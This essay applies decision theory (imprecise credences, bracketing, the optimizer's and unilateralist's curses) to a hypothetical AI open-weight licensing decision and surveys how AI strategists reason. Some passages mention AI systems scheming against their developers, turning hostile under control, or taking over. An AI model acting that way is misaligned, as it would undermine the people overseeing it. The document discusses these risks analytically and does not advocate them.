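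### Whether credences should be single numbers

Many critics reject the ranges. Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a rational person's credences must be single numbers. His argument uses two bets, adapted here to the capability ceiling. The first wins 12 if the world is unbounded and loses 10 if it is bounded. The second wins 12 if the world is bounded and loses 10 if it is unbounded. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 2.

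For an official whose *p* ranges from 0.05 to 0.6, the first bet has an expected value between −8.9 and +3.2, and the second between −1.2 and +10.9. Maximality therefore permits refusing the first bet and then refusing the second when it is offered. An official who refuses both gets nothing, despite having had the chance of a certain gain by taking both. Someone with a single figure for *p* would never refuse both, because the two expected values always add up to 2, so at least one must be positive.

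A *money pump* exploits the same weakness. Suppose the official swaps RESILIENCE for OPEN, then swaps OPEN for a slightly worse version of RESILIENCE, worth 9. Each swap is permissible because neither option beats the other, but together the swaps leave the official 1 unit worse off.

The usual reply is to judge whole plans instead of single steps. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both under every probability, so an official who knows both are coming should rule out that plan at the start. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) adopt a rule of this kind, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz called "wise choice". The objection assumes that people should consider only what lies ahead, and DiGiovanni finds that assumption far less plausible than the normative premise.

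The reply works for a person with a good memory, but it is harder for a government to use, because a new minister may not know or care which bets the last one refused. On the other hand, the bets show that it is costly to have no single probability, but not which probability is right. An official with *p* = 0.05 and another with *p* = 0.6 are both safe from the money pump, and they would adopt opposite policies.

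### Cancelling out and beating chance

Some critics accept that people are unaware of most consequences but think this makes no difference to the choice. The philosopher William MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares have argued along these lines. On this view, if nobody knows whether the unknown effects are good or bad, the two possibilities cancel out in expectation, so the choice should depend on the known effects.

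DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects is different from knowing that they balance out. Suppose a donor to an AI welfare campaign realises that the campaign might help a hostile AI win people's sympathy. That discovery should change the donor's view of the risks nobody has thought of yet, so the donor can no longer assume that the unknown effects balance out. One commenter welcomes this because a known bias can be corrected. DiGiovanni answers that the evidence points in several directions and nobody knows how to combine it.

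Another critic, Lewis, argues that because forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, their guesses about which actions do more good are probably slightly better than chance too, and that a slight advantage is enough to choose by. DiGiovanni accepts the forecasting record as weak evidence. But nobody has ever been able to check a guess about an action's total consequences, and such guesses might depend on something other than the truth, such as which possibilities people find interesting. If so, no one can say whether they are slightly better or slightly worse than chance.

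*The Learning Trap* (2026), by dan.pandori, tries to settle a similar dispute by simulating agents that act on their best guesses and comparing them with agents that treat their options as incomparable. DiGiovanni objected to one of the models because agents exploring an unfamiliar world need time to benefit from what they learn, and nobody knows whether humanity has enough. For the open-weight rule, there is fairly clearly enough time, because a government will see many of a licence's effects within a few years. Guessing and correcting is therefore reasonable, as long as acting on the first guess does nothing irreversible.

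### Longtermism and everyday decisions

Greaves has also defended *longtermism*, roughly the view that people's actions matter most for their effects on the far future. In a 2021 paper, she and MacAskill doubted that imprecise credences undermine it. In their view, no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as one life per $100,000.

Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident. It may be unclear whether an attempt to prevent human extinction is good, even if extinction is clearly bad. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens could help someone build a biological weapon. Warnings about catastrophic risks could draw the attention of people who want to cause a catastrophe. In their view, a reasonable set of probabilities would include some on which AI safety work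 does harm, so it would be indeterminate whether the work is worth funding.

In a later paper (2025), Greaves and MacAskill deny that unawareness is fundamentally different from ordinary uncertainty, because people lack information in both cases and can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that a gambler can describe each outcome exactly, but nobody can describe most of the outcomes that an impartial altruist cares about.

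The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the unawareness argument proves too much, because nobody has a complete model of the consequences of changing jobs or moving abroad, yet people make such decisions well enough. DiGiovanni replies that people are clueless once the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a rough model. Everyday decisions usually fall short of that threshold because people understand what is going on and have made similar decisions before. People trying to improve the whole future have neither that understanding nor that experience. In answer to a question from Ngo, DiGiovanni said that even a theory of politics as good as 20th-century economics would not be enough to judge the founding of an AI safety movement.

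This exchange is the most useful for policymakers because it turns a general doubt into a question about each decision. Passing an AI law is more like founding a movement than changing jobs. But the decision becomes more familiar if officials judge the law by its effects on their citizens over the next twenty years, since they have records of many past licensing schemes.

A simpler response is to carry on as before. If the unawareness argument is right, impartial altruism gives no reason to choose one action over another, so people lose nothing by assuming the argument is wrong. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) develops this idea. DiGiovanni objects that other values could then guide the choice, and may favour different actions. For example, someone who donates to AI safety instead of caring for a sick parent needs to justify that choice.

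### A competition for critics

The Effective Altruism Forum invited people to refute the argument during *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, from 17 to 23 August 2026. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports 76 entries. The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a special one of up to $50,000, and said their minds had "not been significantly changed". All three had published work that treats cluelessness as a real problem, and one had written the argument being challenged, so the outcome is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

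First prize went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, imagines a claim so obscure that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. There are three options:

- Save 100 lives if the claim is true.
- Save 100 lives if the claim is false.
- Save one life for certain.

Neither gamble beats saving one life, because each could have an expected value of less than one life. But tossing a fair coin to decide which gamble to take has an expected value of 50 lives whatever the probability of the claim, so it beats saving one life under every probability in the set. At least one preference is therefore justified, even for someone who accepts all three of DiGiovanni's premises.

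More generally, an option that isn't best under any probability in the set is always worse than some random mixture of the others. Thornley therefore recommends choosing an option that is the only best one under some probability in the set, since nothing beats it. One way to find such an option is to name the probability one would give if forced to, then maximise expected value, which takes clueless people "almost back to where we began".

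Under Thornley's rule, all three policies in the open-weight decision remain permissible, because each is uniquely best for some *p* between 0.05 and 0.6.

Clifton found the argument neat but doubted that it gives people much reason to act. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one probability, but under another it might be terrible, and the employee should leave and campaign for a pause. He was also uneasy about the coin flip, because once the coin lands, the person holds one of the two gambles and no longer has any reason to prefer it to saving one life.

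It is also hard in practice to identify options that are never best. Thornley had proposed a quick test, with the example of a donor who could hardly conclude, just by thinking, that giving $5 to a charity is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01. A commenter pointed out that an option can fail to be better than its neighbours without being worse than them. Thornley agreed that the test fails and that the alternative is much harder to apply.

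In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding (2026) objects to maximality because a single extreme probability can turn a clear preference into complete indecision. For instance, RESILIENCE beats OPEN if every admissible value of *p* is at least 0.11, but no longer does if 0.09 is added to the set.

Vinding proposes judging how strongly the evidence favours an option. One way he suggests is to compare the midpoints of the options' expected-value ranges. With *p* from 0.05 to 0.6, the midpoint is 6 for RESTRICT, −12.5 for OPEN and 10 for RESILIENCE, so RESILIENCE ranks first. The strength of each preference can be measured by dividing the gap between two midpoints by half the combined width of their ranges, which gives 0.82 for RESILIENCE over OPEN but only 0.18 for RESILIENCE over RESTRICT.

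Clifton mainly worried that nobody knows where such ranges end. If the highest admissible *p* were 0.75 instead of 0.6, the midpoint for RESTRICT would rise to 12 and RESTRICT would win. An official who cannot defend a single number may find it just as hard to defend 0.6 as the upper limit. Still, the official could at least use Vinding's measure to see that the case against OPEN is much stronger than the case against RESTRICT.

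### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Another response, which Kollin and colleagues call **bracketing**, is to set aside the effects for which no probability seems justified and decide by the rest. In their example, a donor can either buy malaria nets or grant a sick child's wish. The nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the sick child. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, and anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys the nets.

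Granting the wish has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The expected value of buying the nets is between −60 and +15, so neither option beats the other. The difficulty comes entirely from future generations. If the donor ignores them, the nets are better by 10 to 1, as most people would expect.

Bracketing comes in two forms. In the *bottom-up* form, the donor considers the people affected one at a time, drops everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. In the *top-down* form, the donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom the total effect clearly favours one option. Both favour the nets, but they can disagree, as in this example with three people and two equally mysterious states of the world:

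| Option | Effects in state 1 | Total | Effects in state 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 11 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Ann, the first person, is better off under A in either state. Whether the other two are better off under A or B depends on the state. Bottom-up bracketing therefore counts only Ann and selects A, although B does more total good in either state. Top-down bracketing evaluates the three as a group and selects B. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for that reason.

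*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends the bottom-up form on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Ann has a clear complaint if the donor chooses B, and nobody has a clear complaint about A. This is a respectable moral view, but an odd one for a government, which would be knowingly choosing a policy that would do less good overall.

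### Going round in circles

Both forms of bracketing can rank options in a circle. Suppose that the effects on two people are as follows:

| Option | Effects in state 1 | Effects in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for the second person, so the first person's interests decide and A wins. B beats C in the same way. But C is clearly better than A for the second person, by at least 8 units. This outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so C beats A and the ranking is circular.

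Someone with such a ranking might choose a worse outcome than one they could have had. Suppose they hold A and expect offers to swap it, first for B and later for C. If they still held A at the last step, they would swap it for C. They prefer B to C, so they would take B at the first step. If somebody now offers them a slightly spoiled version of A, they should accept it, because they prefer even that to the B they expect to end up with. Yet they could have kept A itself by refusing every swap.

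Kollin and colleagues avoid this by applying the ordinary comparison to whole plans before they bracket anything. Spoiled A is worse than C when everyone counts, and C is available, so they rule out any plan that leads to spoiled A. That leaves the two plans that end in B and C, and bracketing then selects B. The drawback is that the person has to turn down spoiled A for B, even though bracketing would favor spoiled A if those were the only two options. They aren't sure that their version is the best one, since it may not always recommend gathering information when that seems sensible.

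### Why bracketing favours causes close to home

People are usually more clueless about the far future than about the next few years, so bracketing tends to remove the far future from the calculation. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes such as malaria nets over attempts to shape the long run.

The same thing can happen in AI policy. Suppose RESTRICT makes today's software developers worse off by 5 units in either world, and its effect on everybody else is −15 in the bounded world and +65 in the unbounded one. The totals are still −20 and +60. With *p* from 0.05 to 0.6, the expected effect on everybody else lies between −11 and +33, so bracketing sets those people aside and counts only the developers. Under bracketing, the government should then do nothing rather than adopt the licence, because the developers' loss is certain, even though the possible gain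 to everybody else is thirteen times as large.

Bracketing gives a more attractive result for RESILIENCE. If its benefit to today's hospitals and power companies is a firm 10 and its effect on later generations is anywhere from −15 to +5, its total payoff ranges from −5 to +15. Setting later generations aside leaves only the benefit of 10, so RESILIENCE is again better than doing nothing.

Both results depend on how the analyst groups the effects, a problem DiGiovanni has raised himself. A donor might be sure that malaria nets save lives and clueless about their other effects, but could equally claim to be sure that the nets make some enormous happy future less likely and clueless about everything else. Impartial Partially answers that individual people are the natural units, so the analyst has no choice about the grouping. But then bracketing may settle very little. DiGiovanni expects donated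 nets to be clearly good for some people in the far future and clearly bad for others, and nobody knows how those effects balance.

*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies the same idea to moral theories. If impartial altruism favours neither option, people can set it aside and follow another of their moral views that does favour one.

### Whether an unknown ceiling makes anyone clueless

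Greaves notes that her definition of complex cluelessness applies beyond charity, to governments deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes and to individuals choosing a degree or considering giving up coffee. In each case there are good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people accept that such decisions are partly arbitrary and make them anyway. She suggests that would-be altruists who feel paralysed may be making too much of the arbitrariness, or that their discomfort may have another cause.

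By that definition, the open-weight decision already qualifies if nobody can justify a figure for *p*, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. But a useful way to tell how deep the trouble goes is to ask whether learning the ceiling would settle the choice. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, recommends a similar exercise, which starts with a button that is certain to prevent a catastrophe and adds one doubt at a time until the preference for pressing it becomes arbitrary. For the open-weight rule, the steps might be:

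| What the official doesn't know | Options that nothing beats today | Best option after learning the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Which world will arrive, with *p* = 0.3 | RESILIENCE | OPEN if bounded, RESTRICT if unbounded |
| The same, with *p* anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6 | All three policies | OPEN if bounded, RESTRICT if unbounded |
| Also whether licence holders would abuse a superintelligence, so that RESTRICT yields −60 to +60 in the unbounded world | All three policies | OPEN if bounded, unclear if unbounded |
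| Also whether each option's long-run effects are hugely good or hugely bad | All four options | Unclear in both worlds |

In the first two rows, the official faces ordinary uncertainty, even though no single probability is justified in the second. The possible outcomes are clear, evidence about the ceiling will keep arriving, and learning where the ceiling is would end the dispute. Uncertainty about the ceiling alone is therefore ordinary uncertainty. In the last two rows, the official doesn't know whether a policy helps or harms even in a given world, so no discovery about the limits of AI would be enough to end the dispute.

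A real decision's place in the table depends partly on whose interests count and for how long. A law meant to serve a country's citizens for twenty years probably belongs in one of the first three rows. A donor who cares equally about everyone who will ever live has a much stronger reason to worry that their decision belongs in the last row.

Whether a probability seems justified also depends on how much more people could work out. Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) treats unawareness as a lack of time to think through facts one already has. On that view, people can estimate the chance that a further consideration would reverse their choice, and keep thinking until that chance is low enough. This method suits officials who haven't yet considered, say, how a licence would affect hospital software. It helps less with a superintelligence, because many of the relevant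 facts don't exist yet.

In *AMA* (2026), an online question session, DiGiovanni agreed that people are clueless mostly because they lack information and good theories, so cluelessness could in principle end. He thinks the requirements for ending it are very demanding, but that sufficiently advanced AI might be able to meet them.

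## Checking a favourable verdict before acting on it

Every method ends by ranking one option above the others. That option is worth checking again, because a policy is more likely to rank first if someone has overestimated its value.

### Why the winner tends to disappoint

Suppose a ministry orders estimates for ten policies, none of which would do any good or harm. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 units. The highest of the ten estimates will still be about +15 on average, but the ministry will gain nothing by adopting that policy.

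Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

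The inflation shrinks when the options differ in true value. If three policies are worth −10, 0 and +10 and the errors are as before, the winner's estimate is about 5.4 units too high, and the winner is the right choice 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) give the 5.4 as a correction to their earlier figure of 2.2.

It also matters whether the errors are linked. If two options are equally good, and each is equally likely to be rated too high or too low, independent errors give a 75% chance that at least one is overrated and that an overrated option is chosen. If both estimates rest on the same mistake, the chance is only 50%. The errors for RESTRICT and OPEN are linked in the opposite way, because an official who sets *p* too high will overrate RESTRICT and underrate OPEN. Any error in *p* therefore makes one of the two look better than it should, which makes the problem worse than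 it would be with independent errors.

Minimax regret has the same problem, because it compares each option with the best result in each world, and that best result is the highest of several estimates.

An inflated estimate doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice. As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the curse is that the decision-maker expects too much. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the option with the highest estimate is usually still the best choice.

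Choosing the option with the highest estimate goes wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charities, half with good evidence and half speculative. The two groups were equally effective on average, but the errors for the speculative ones were four times as large. A speculative charity ranked first 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Choosing only among the charities with good evidence saved nearly twice as many lives in the simulation as choosing among all 30.

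### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior guess, made before the analysis, about what such options are usually worth:

revised estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior guess

*w* = 1 / (1 + (spread of the errors / spread of the true values)²)

A less reliable estimate gets a smaller weight *w*. Suppose policies on new technologies are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The estimate for RESTRICT depends on guesses about superintelligence and has a standard error of 10, so its weight is 0.5. The estimate for RESILIENCE has a standard error of 5, so its weight is 0.8.

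| | RESTRICT, estimated | RESTRICT, revised | RESILIENCE, estimated | RESILIENCE, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.4 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The break-even credence for RESTRICT rises from 0.375 to 0.45, so the winner changes at *p* = 0.4. If OPEN's estimate is as unreliable as RESTRICT's, OPEN now wins only when *p* is below 0.04, instead of below 0.10.

Shrinking an estimated gain towards a prior guess can turn it into a loss only if the prior is negative. At *p* = 0.3, RESTRICT beats doing nothing by 4 units. If earlier technology laws did 5 units of harm on average, using that as the prior and weighting the two equally gives a revised figure of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−5) = −0.5.

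The inputs are hard to find because nobody observes the true values and AI policy has no long record of predictions to compare with results. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* similarly objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. GiveWell, which ranks charities, makes no explicit correction for the curse for similar reasons, though titotal notes that GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from one experiment.

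Officials can partly avoid this problem by calculating how far an estimate would have to shrink to change the winner. If RESILIENCE stays at 10, RESTRICT loses its lead when its estimate falls by a sixth at *p* = 0.4, or by four fifths at *p* = 0.9. The first lead is too small to act on, but the second would hold even if the estimate were much too high.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the curse to lists of threats to humanity, on which AI often ranks first. In the model, a researcher rates 100 threats and is typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 either way. In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked threat is more than 50,000 times too high. titotal warns that the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. Much of the result depends on assuming that the errors vary far more than the dangers do, and evidence specific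 to AI could justify a different assumption. Still, the model is a reason for caution for anyone who took up AI risk because it topped such a list.

### When one optimist is enough

Selection can also favour people who underestimate the harm of acting. In 1859, many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

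Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the **unilateralist's curse**. When any one of several actors can do something alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, even if all of them want only the common good. If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *q* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

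1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If ten actors each have an independent 20% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. It would be nearer 20% if all ten relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

Publishing model weights fits the pattern closely. If ten companies hold comparable models and nine decide that release is too dangerous, the tenth can still make their caution pointless by publishing its own.

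The same errors of judgement that cause too many releases also cause too few agreements to prevent them, when those agreements need everybody's consent. Suppose the licence starts only after ten countries have ratified an agreement that would do good. If each country has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking the agreement harmful, it fails 89% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy:

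- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not bring agreement, and sometimes the information is itself the danger.
- Each can demand a larger expected benefit. In an example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 10 units, two actors should each act only if their estimate is above about 5, and four only if it is above 10.
- Each can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, through existing law, a vote, or a guess at how a vote would go.

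Voting is powerful when the companies' errors are independent, because the chance that six or more of the ten make the mistake is then only about 0.6%. Deciding who votes is harder. A company that thought such models too dangerous to build has no weights to publish, so a poll of companies that could publish leaves out some of the most cautious judges.

### Whether deference would block good acts

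Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also lists Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others who did good by defying the people around them. Fear of punishment, loyalty and the wish to fit in already discourage such people, and a principle of deference would discourage them more.

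Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might have done net harm. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg's leak. The curse could also have been useful in the past because it offset too much conformity. Their earlier draft, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, says that if this conformity persists, removing only the curse could make things worse. It adds that deference helps powerful groups act together. AI companies that agree to keep their weights private, for example, may be protecting the public or their profits.

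Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, finds that institutions often already deal with the curse. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should send it on to later trials despite signs of side effects, because those trials exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories.

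That seems the right place to draw the line, and published weights are on the dangerous side because nobody can withdraw them later. The case for deferring is weaker for acts that others can stop or reverse, and it hardly applies to speaking up. One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* similarly recommended forming your own judgement but acting together with others.

### Looking for ways to backfire

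The last check is to ask how the policy could do harm by a route that the table leaves out. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) collects eight such routes, prompted by Holden Karnofsky's remark that he can't be confident his own work does more good than harm. Schmied doesn't sort them by the capability ceiling, but most fall on one side of it or the other, and two have to be split between the sides.

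| How safety work could do harm | Does it depend on the ceiling? |
|---|---|
| It speeds up AI, through its findings or by attracting talent and money | Yes. Faster progress towards a ceiling may just bring benefits sooner |
| It makes a takeover by people more likely than one by AI, and the people are worse | Yes. The comparison matters only if AI could take over |
| Controlling AI makes it hostile | Largely. A hostile system does less damage if its abilities are limited |
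| Policy concentrates power, which helps authoritarians, or spreads it, which helps criminals | Largely, as with RESTRICT and OPEN |
| Policy is badly drafted, divides the public or raises the risk of war | No |
| Activists turn people against the cause | No |
| Weak or misleading work makes people feel safe | No, though the price of feeling safe is higher without a ceiling |
| The field loses its integrity as it grows | No |
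| AI systems have interests of their own, and control harms them | No. How capable a system is and whether it can suffer are different questions |
| For the same reason, preventing human extinction is worth less | Yes. It matters only if AI could cause extinction |

The first route has some precedent. Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed to varying degrees to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

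Schmied considers the danger of "crying wolf" minor and leaves it out. This danger also depends on the capability ceiling, but the harm occurs if AI capabilities turn out to be bounded, because people who warned of superintelligence then lose credibility.

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) describes another way a safety measure could do harm. Chalk helps a rock climber get higher, so if she is going to fall anyway, it makes the fall worse. Likewise, a safety measure that only postpones an AI system's first serious failure may let the system become more powerful before it fails. The argument is strongest if AI capabilities have no ceiling, because under a low ceiling a late failure is little worse than an early one. It doesn't apply to measures that prevent the failure or limit the damage.

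In *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on such risks, Wei Dai similarly argues that company leaders won't release a system with faults they can see. Fixing those faults therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to address the faults they can't see.

RESTRICT can backfire in its own way, which Commey (2026) models in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Withholding a model delays only those who can't get a substitute. In Commey's baseline, well-equipped attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get one by theft, copying or other means, while ordinary defenders take 1.43. After a year, 61% of these attackers would have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders, so restriction would have delayed defenders more. But casual criminals have few substitutes, so open release gives them almost the full benefit of the model, and Commey doesn't conclude that release is better. The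 outcome here depends on how easily each group can get a substitute, not on the limits of the AI's capability.

A harm affects the break-even credence differently if it depends on the capability ceiling. If RESTRICT would cause 10 units of political conflict in either world, its values fall to −30 and +50, and it overtakes RESILIENCE only at *p* = 0.5. If it causes the extra 10 units of harm only in the unbounded world, the break-even credence is 0.43. Better forecasts of AI progress help with harm that occurs only in the unbounded world but can't reduce harm that occurs in both.

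Finding a route proves little by itself, because a determined critic can find one for any policy. Schmied still thinks, with little confidence, that AI safety work has probably done more good than harm. Unless the search also covers OPEN, RESILIENCE and doing nothing, the option that gets the most scrutiny will lose for that reason alone. The search will also miss routes nobody has thought of, which is the problem of unawareness again.

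### A checklist

| Check | Result that should change the decision |
|---|---|
| How many options did the analysts compare, including drafts they dropped, and how reliable is each estimate? | A plausible amount of shrinking puts the winner behind a better-evidenced option or below doing nothing. Choose that option, or pay for a better estimate |
| Who else could take this step alone, and what have they decided? | Others with similar evidence have held back, and nobody could undo the step. Wait, and put it to a wider group |
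| Could one refusal block the plan? | Most of the others favour it, and the one refusing has no evidence they lack. That party should give way |
| How could each option backfire, and by how much in each world? | Subtracting a plausible harm moves the break-even credence past the official's own *p*. Switch, or redesign the policy to close that route |

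## Which methods AI strategists use and where they disagree

Few AI strategists name the decision rule they follow, so readers usually have to infer it from the argument. Even when strategists state a rule, their reasoning can differ from it. The people and organisations below are only a selection of those who explain their choices in public, so they can't show how common each method is.

### A base case and a hedge

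Sullivan and Feldman come closest to a full procedure. Policymakers first select a *base case*, the world they think most likely, and ask whether each proposal makes sense there. Next they look for ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the worlds where the United States is most exposed, even if those worlds are unlikely. Then they hedge by working out which policies succeed in several worlds, which a government could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved false. Sullivan and Feldman also recommend that the government keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds.

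Sullivan and Feldman describe this as thinking in probabilities, but they give no probability for any world and don't say which is their base case. The reasoning they show is closer to a search for robust options.

For the open-weight rule, an official with *p* = 0.3 would take the bounded world as the base case and start with OPEN. The official would then see that OPEN loses 80 in the unbounded world, and would hedge by switching to RESILIENCE. An official with *p* = 0.6 would start with RESTRICT and might keep it, because its worst outcome is a loss of only 20. Maximising expected value gives the same answers in both cases. The two methods differ when *p* is between 0.375 and 0.5, because the bounded world is still the base case but RESTRICT already has a higher expected value than RESILIENCE. An official who picks RESILIENCE in that range gives up at most 10 units of expected value.

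A base case is a weaker guide when there are eight possible worlds. Suppose an official assigns a 60% probability to the more likely answer to each of the three questions, and the answers are independent. The most likely world then has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%, so a policy designed only for that world would be designed for the wrong one almost four times in five. A government would therefore have to rely mostly on the hedge, but Sullivan and Feldman don't say how much of the base-case gain it should give up for it.

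Two essays by RAND researchers also try to avoid relying on a forecast. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that recent presidents could see many of the trends behind the crises that upset their plans, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest versions. They want officials to be ready to adapt, whether those officials are bullish or bearish about AI. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two goals for all sides: a world in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and enough international stability to build it. People who disagree about AI's capability limits could accept both goals and still disagree about whether a licence would advance those goals.

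### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an **evidence dilemma** facing governments. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. Narayanan was a senior adviser and Kapoor a member of the writing group, and people who take superintelligence much more seriously also held these roles. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its present pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. They make no policy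 recommendations, so they state no decision rule.

The dilemma compares the regrets of two mistakes without putting numbers on them, so a government can't use it to judge which mistake is worse. In the open-weight table, a government that adopts RESTRICT too early has a regret of 40 in the bounded world, while one that does nothing has a regret of 60 in the unbounded world. Bengio and colleagues do see an important role for resilience, because other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

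### Working on at nearly even odds

Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, doubts that anybody can be confident such work helps. In an October 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked him whether people on well-defined projects could be 60% sure of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he tends to think the odds are "worse than 51/49", and that they approach 50/50 as people think of more considerations.

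Karnofsky's example is research on detecting and preventing AI systems that scheme against their developers, which might draw people away from a different approach that would have worked. He also mentions a false sense of safety and a takeover by people worse than the AI, both on Schmied's list of dangers. He can even imagine that the AI would have had better values than its makers.

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) paraphrases this as a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. His own statement was less exact, because Wiblin's question had grouped neutral results with harmful ones.

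Karnofsky works on AI anyway because he thinks it is probably the most important cause and the one with the highest return. This is expected-value reasoning. If a project does equal amounts of good or harm, and *q* is the chance that it does good, its expected value is

(2*q* − 1) × size of the effect

If a project has a 51% chance (*q* = 0.51) of doing 1,000 units of good and otherwise does 1,000 units of harm, its expected value is 20 units, twice a certain gain of 10. Karnofsky accepts that uncertainty about whether AI work helps or harms reduces its advantage over other causes, and he doesn't think it is orders of magnitude better than them.

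Wiblin objected that doubling all AI safety work could hardly be as risky as a single project. Karnofsky agreed, because random errors partly cancel out in a large group. If 1,000 projects of equal size each have an independent 51% chance of helping, the chance that more than half of them help is about 73%. For 10,000 projects, it is about 98%. But errors don't cancel out this way unless they are independent. If every project relies on the same mistaken view of the capability ceiling, adding projects increases the harm.

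He also seems to use a second method, which he doesn't name: he favours measures that do some good even if few companies adopt them. If ten companies have similar models, protecting three from sabotage leaves the world with three reliable suppliers, but protecting three from theft achieves almost nothing, because a thief can steal from the other seven. RESTRICT is more like protection from theft, since one company outside the licence can undo it.

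### Stepping down over the same doubt

Jesse Clifton concluded instead that it no longer made sense for him to lead the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He had believed for six years that this work was the most important in the world. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) explains that he had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether it reduces or increases expected suffering.

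The other researchers on the conceptual team at the Center on Long-Term Risk, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view, but the board and the rest of the staff had not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but remained convinced that the work should continue. According to its 2025 review, the center was raising $400,000 to meet its budget for the following year.

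Clifton planned to split his time between helping with the handover and leading animal welfare grants at the funder Polaris Ventures. He thought his values were more likely to support the grantmaking, but that cluelessness might undermine it too. The move resembles the bracketing he later helped develop.

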